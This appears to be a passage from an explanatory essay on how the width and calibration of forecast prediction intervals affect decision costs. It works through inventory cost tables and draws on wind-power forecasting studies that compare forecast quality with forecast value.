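With a shortage cost of 9 per unit and a surplus cost of 1, the rule gives the 90% quantile, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With costs of 99 and 1, it gives the 99% quantile, 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Each planner calculates the order from the standard deviation they believe in, but the true one determines what the order costs. If the order is k true standard deviations above the mean, the expected cost is

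20 × [c × k + (s + c) × (φ(k) − k × Q(k))],

where φ(k) is the height of the standard bell curve at k and Q(k) is the probability of a value above k.

| Shortage and surplus costs | Believed standard deviation | Order | Chance of a shortage | Expected shortage cost | Expected surplus cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 112.8 | 26% | 28.4 | 16.0 | 44.4 |
| 9 and 1 | 20 | 125.6 | 10% | 8.5 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
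| 9 and 1 | 40 | 151.3 | 0.5% | 0.3 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| 99 and 1 | 10 | 123.3 | 12% | 119.7 | 24.5 | 144.2 |
| 99 and 1 | 20 | 146.5 | 1% | 6.7 | 46.6 | 53.3 |
| 99 and 1 | 40 | 193.1 | almost 0% | 0.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 |

When each unit short costs 9 and each unsold unit costs 1, the planner with the wide band does worst. That planner orders 26 more units than the best quantity, and nearly all of them go unsold. The extra units add about 25 to the surplus cost and reduce the shortage cost by only 8.

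When a shortage costs 99 per unit and a surplus costs 1, the planner with the narrow band does worst. Ordering 23 units too few saves 22 in surplus costs but adds 113 in shortage costs, so the excess cost over the best order rises from 9 to 91. With the wide band, it rises only from 16 to 40, because each surplus unit still costs only 1.

In this example, the two errors do equal harm when a shortage costs about 24 times as much as a surplus. The interval score for a 90% band corresponds to a ratio of 19 at each limit, which is why it penalises the two errors almost equally. If shortages and surpluses cost the same, the best order is the median, so all three planners order 100 units and the width of the band makes no difference.

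Messner, Pinson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, give the usual rule for deciding whether to act, which is to act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If a flood barrier costs £1,000 to put up and prevents a loss of £20,000, the owner should put it up when the probability of a flood is above 5%. For a central 90% band, that means when the upper limit is above flood level. If the river's level is normally distributed, an owner whose band is half the correct width will wait until the true probability is 21%, while one whose band is twice the correct width will act at 0.05%.

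### Forecast quality and forecast value

*Wind Energy* (2013) uses Murphy's 1993 distinction between a forecast's quality, which is how well it describes the outcomes regardless of how it is used, and its value, which is what a user gains by using it in a decision. The paper adds that nobody yet knew how better scores or calibration would translate into value, especially for users who don't make the best use of a forecast.

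Messner and colleagues give an example in which the more accurate forecast is less useful. A wind farm operator wants to schedule maintenance for hours with no output. Over 6,789 hours at an Australian wind farm, a statistical model correctly classified 91% of hours as suitable or unsuitable, and a simple rule based on predicted wind speed correctly classified 90%. But the model identified only one of the 594 suitable hours, while the simple rule identified 206. It also gave 305 false alarms, so its advantage depends on what a wasted maintenance visit costs.

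Forecasts with the same squared error can differ in value. *A Contextual Bandit Approach for Value-oriented Prediction Interval Forecasting* (2022) describes two that lead to different costs when a grid operator uses them to decide which power plants to run.

Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis (2006), in *On the Quality and Value of Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Generation*, measured the value of forecasts in money. They simulated a Danish wind farm selling its output on the Dutch electricity market in 2002. The owner offered an amount of energy the day before and paid a penalty for any difference between the offer and the output. The penalty averaged €10.93 for each megawatt-hour above the offer and €4.03 for each one below it, so offering too much cost less than offering too little.

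Offering the expected output earned roughly 85% of what perfect forecasts would have earned. Using the whole forecast distribution to choose the offer with the lowest expected penalty raised this to about 90%. The total difference between offers and actual output rose from 47–50% of the energy produced to 61–62%, but about three quarters of it was now in the direction with the lower penalty. The simulation assumed that the owner knew each quarter's average penalties in advance, so a real owner would probably gain less.

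### Is some undercoverage worth accepting?

The argument for tolerating undercoverage is that a narrower band can be more useful even if it misses more often. Yaniv and Foster proposed in 1997 that researchers should judge ranges by their usefulness as well as their calibration. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, co-written by Mandelkern, gives the example of a dinner guest who says they will arrive at "5:30ish". A 90% range might be "between 5 and 8", which is much less helpful to the host.

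One reader of the essay replied that the guest can give a 50% range, and only needs a wider one when someone asks for 90%. This seems right. The essay also cites a study in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then guessed, on average, that six contained the true value, so they apparently knew that 90% was too high a label for their ranges.

The label matters because users calculate from it. The narrow planner's 90% band runs from about 84 to 116. If it were labeled 59%, its true coverage, a planner who knew demand was normally distributed could work out that the standard deviation was 20 and order the right amount.

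The choice is harder when the better-informed forecaster is also overconfident. Suppose one forecaster can't predict how demand will vary from its mean of 100, and issues calibrated 90% bands of ±33. A second forecaster can predict three quarters of the variance, so their errors have a standard deviation of 10, but this forecaster believes it is 5. The second forecaster's 90% bands are therefore only ±8 and cover 59% of outcomes. The table gives the expected cost of following each forecaster, and of following the second after correcting the width of the bands.

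| Forecaster | Coverage | Cost with 9 and 1 | Cost with 99 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informed, calibrated | 90% | 35.1 | 53.3 |
| Better informed, overconfident | 59% | 22.2 | 72.1 |
| Better informed, corrected | 90% | 17.5 | 26.7 |

With costs of 9 and 1, the overconfident forecaster is clearly the better choice, even though four outcomes in ten fall outside its band. The other forecaster becomes the better choice once a shortage costs more than about 45 times as much as a surplus. The corrected forecast is best in both cases, so a user who can correct the band has no reason to accept the undercoverage.

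The wind power researchers make coverage a minimum requirement for a similar reason. Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis treat reliability, their word for calibration, as the primary requirement and sharpness as added value, because recalibration can improve reliability but can't improve a method's ability to tell one situation from another. Messner and colleagues regard reliability as something a forecast either has or lacks, and advise against ranking forecasts by it.

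The same reasoning counts against rejecting a well-informed forecaster for undercoverage that a user could correct. It makes more sense to require adequate coverage from the band that the user finally acts on. If there are too few past outcomes to correct the band and a shortage would be very expensive, the calibrated but less informed forecaster is safer.

Correcting a band's coverage may worsen its interval score only slightly, if at all. Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, applied conformal corrections to six methods' 90% bands at two British wind farms, for horizons from 30 minutes to a day. Two of the methods needed day-ahead bands roughly 10–25% wider. But in 30 of the 36 comparisons the interval score stayed the same or improved, and in the other six it worsened by less than 0.3%.

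Small shortfalls in coverage also do little harm. A planner who believes the standard deviation is 18 when it is 20 has 90% bands that cover 86% of outcomes. This raises the expected cost by 1% with costs of 9 and 1, and by 3% with costs of 99 and 1. The Dutch simulation gave a similar result. One forecast's quantiles deviated from their stated probabilities by 0.69 percentage points on average and another's by 0.46, but the first was sharper, and using either earned almost the same amount. Pinson and colleagues considered both forecasts reliable because the deviations were so small, so the result does not show that bands are harmless when they miss several times as often as they should.

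### What to ask for beyond one band

Neither limit of a single band is likely to be the quantile that a particular decision needs. The upper limit of a central 90% band is the 95% quantile, which is the best order only if a shortage costs 19 times as much as a surplus. If a shortage costs 9 times as much, the best order is the upper limit of an 80% band, and a planner with the correct standard deviation who orders the 95% quantile instead pays 6% more than necessary. If it costs 99 times as much, the best order is the upper limit of a 98% band, and the same planner pays 40% more than necessary.

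In their 2007 report on wind power, Pinson and colleagues note that bands at 90% or above can be "embarrassingly wide", while a 50% band misses half the time. They mention 75–85% as a compromise, but suggest publishing a set of quantiles that describes the whole distribution, so that users with different costs can take the quantile they need. Extreme quantiles require long records, however. By the rank rule in the previous section, a 99% upper limit requires at least 99 past errors.

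A user who knows the costs can also ask for the relevant quantile directly. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) describes models fitted to minimise the expected cost of the decision instead of the forecast error. For wind power offers, this can mean estimating a single quantile whose level is based on long-run average penalties.

But the costs may change. Under the stocking rule, penalties in the Dutch market made the 98% quantile the best choice in the first quarter of 2002, the 89% quantile in the second, and roughly the median in the other two. *Online Decision Making for Trading Wind Energy* (2022) points out that traders generally know neither the best level nor the true distribution of output. Misjudging the costs can do nearly as much harm as using a narrow band. A planner who has the correct standard deviation but assumes costs of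 9 and 1 when they are really 99 and 1 has an expected cost of 120, compared with 53 for the best order.

The forecaster's past record should include the number, size and direction of the misses. With costs of 99 and 1, the narrow planner runs short 12 times as often as the middle planner, and its average shortage is 10 units, compared with 7 for the middle planner. Somers expresses misses at wind farms as energy, multiplying how far output fell outside the band, in megawatts, by half an hour. For a 28.7-megawatt farm, a miss of 10% of capacity comes to 1.4 megawatt-hours.

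The cost of such a miss depends on when it happens. On 8 January 2025, a shortfall in forecast wind helped push British balancing prices to £2,900 per megawatt-hour. At that price, falling short by 1.4 megawatt-hours would cost about £4,100. Producing 1.4 megawatt-hours more than forecast might earn little, or even incur a charge, if the grid already had a surplus. It therefore helps to check how often past misses coincided with high prices.

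Somers also shows why users need a plan for outcomes outside the band. Correcting the bands separately for low, medium and high forecast wind speeds reduced the energy missed in high winds by over 40%, compared with a single correction for all speeds. It also made the bands 2–4% narrower on average. But in 16% of high-wind periods, the weather forecast had predicted only average wind. Coverage in those periods was about 55% with or without either correction.

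Such a plan can save more than a better band would. Suppose the planners facing costs of 99 and 1 can arrange an emergency supplier, cutting the cost of each missing unit from 99 to 9. The best order then falls from 147 units to 126. Before the supplier's fee, the arrangement saves the planner with the correct band 18, the one with the wide band 41 and the one with the narrow band 100.
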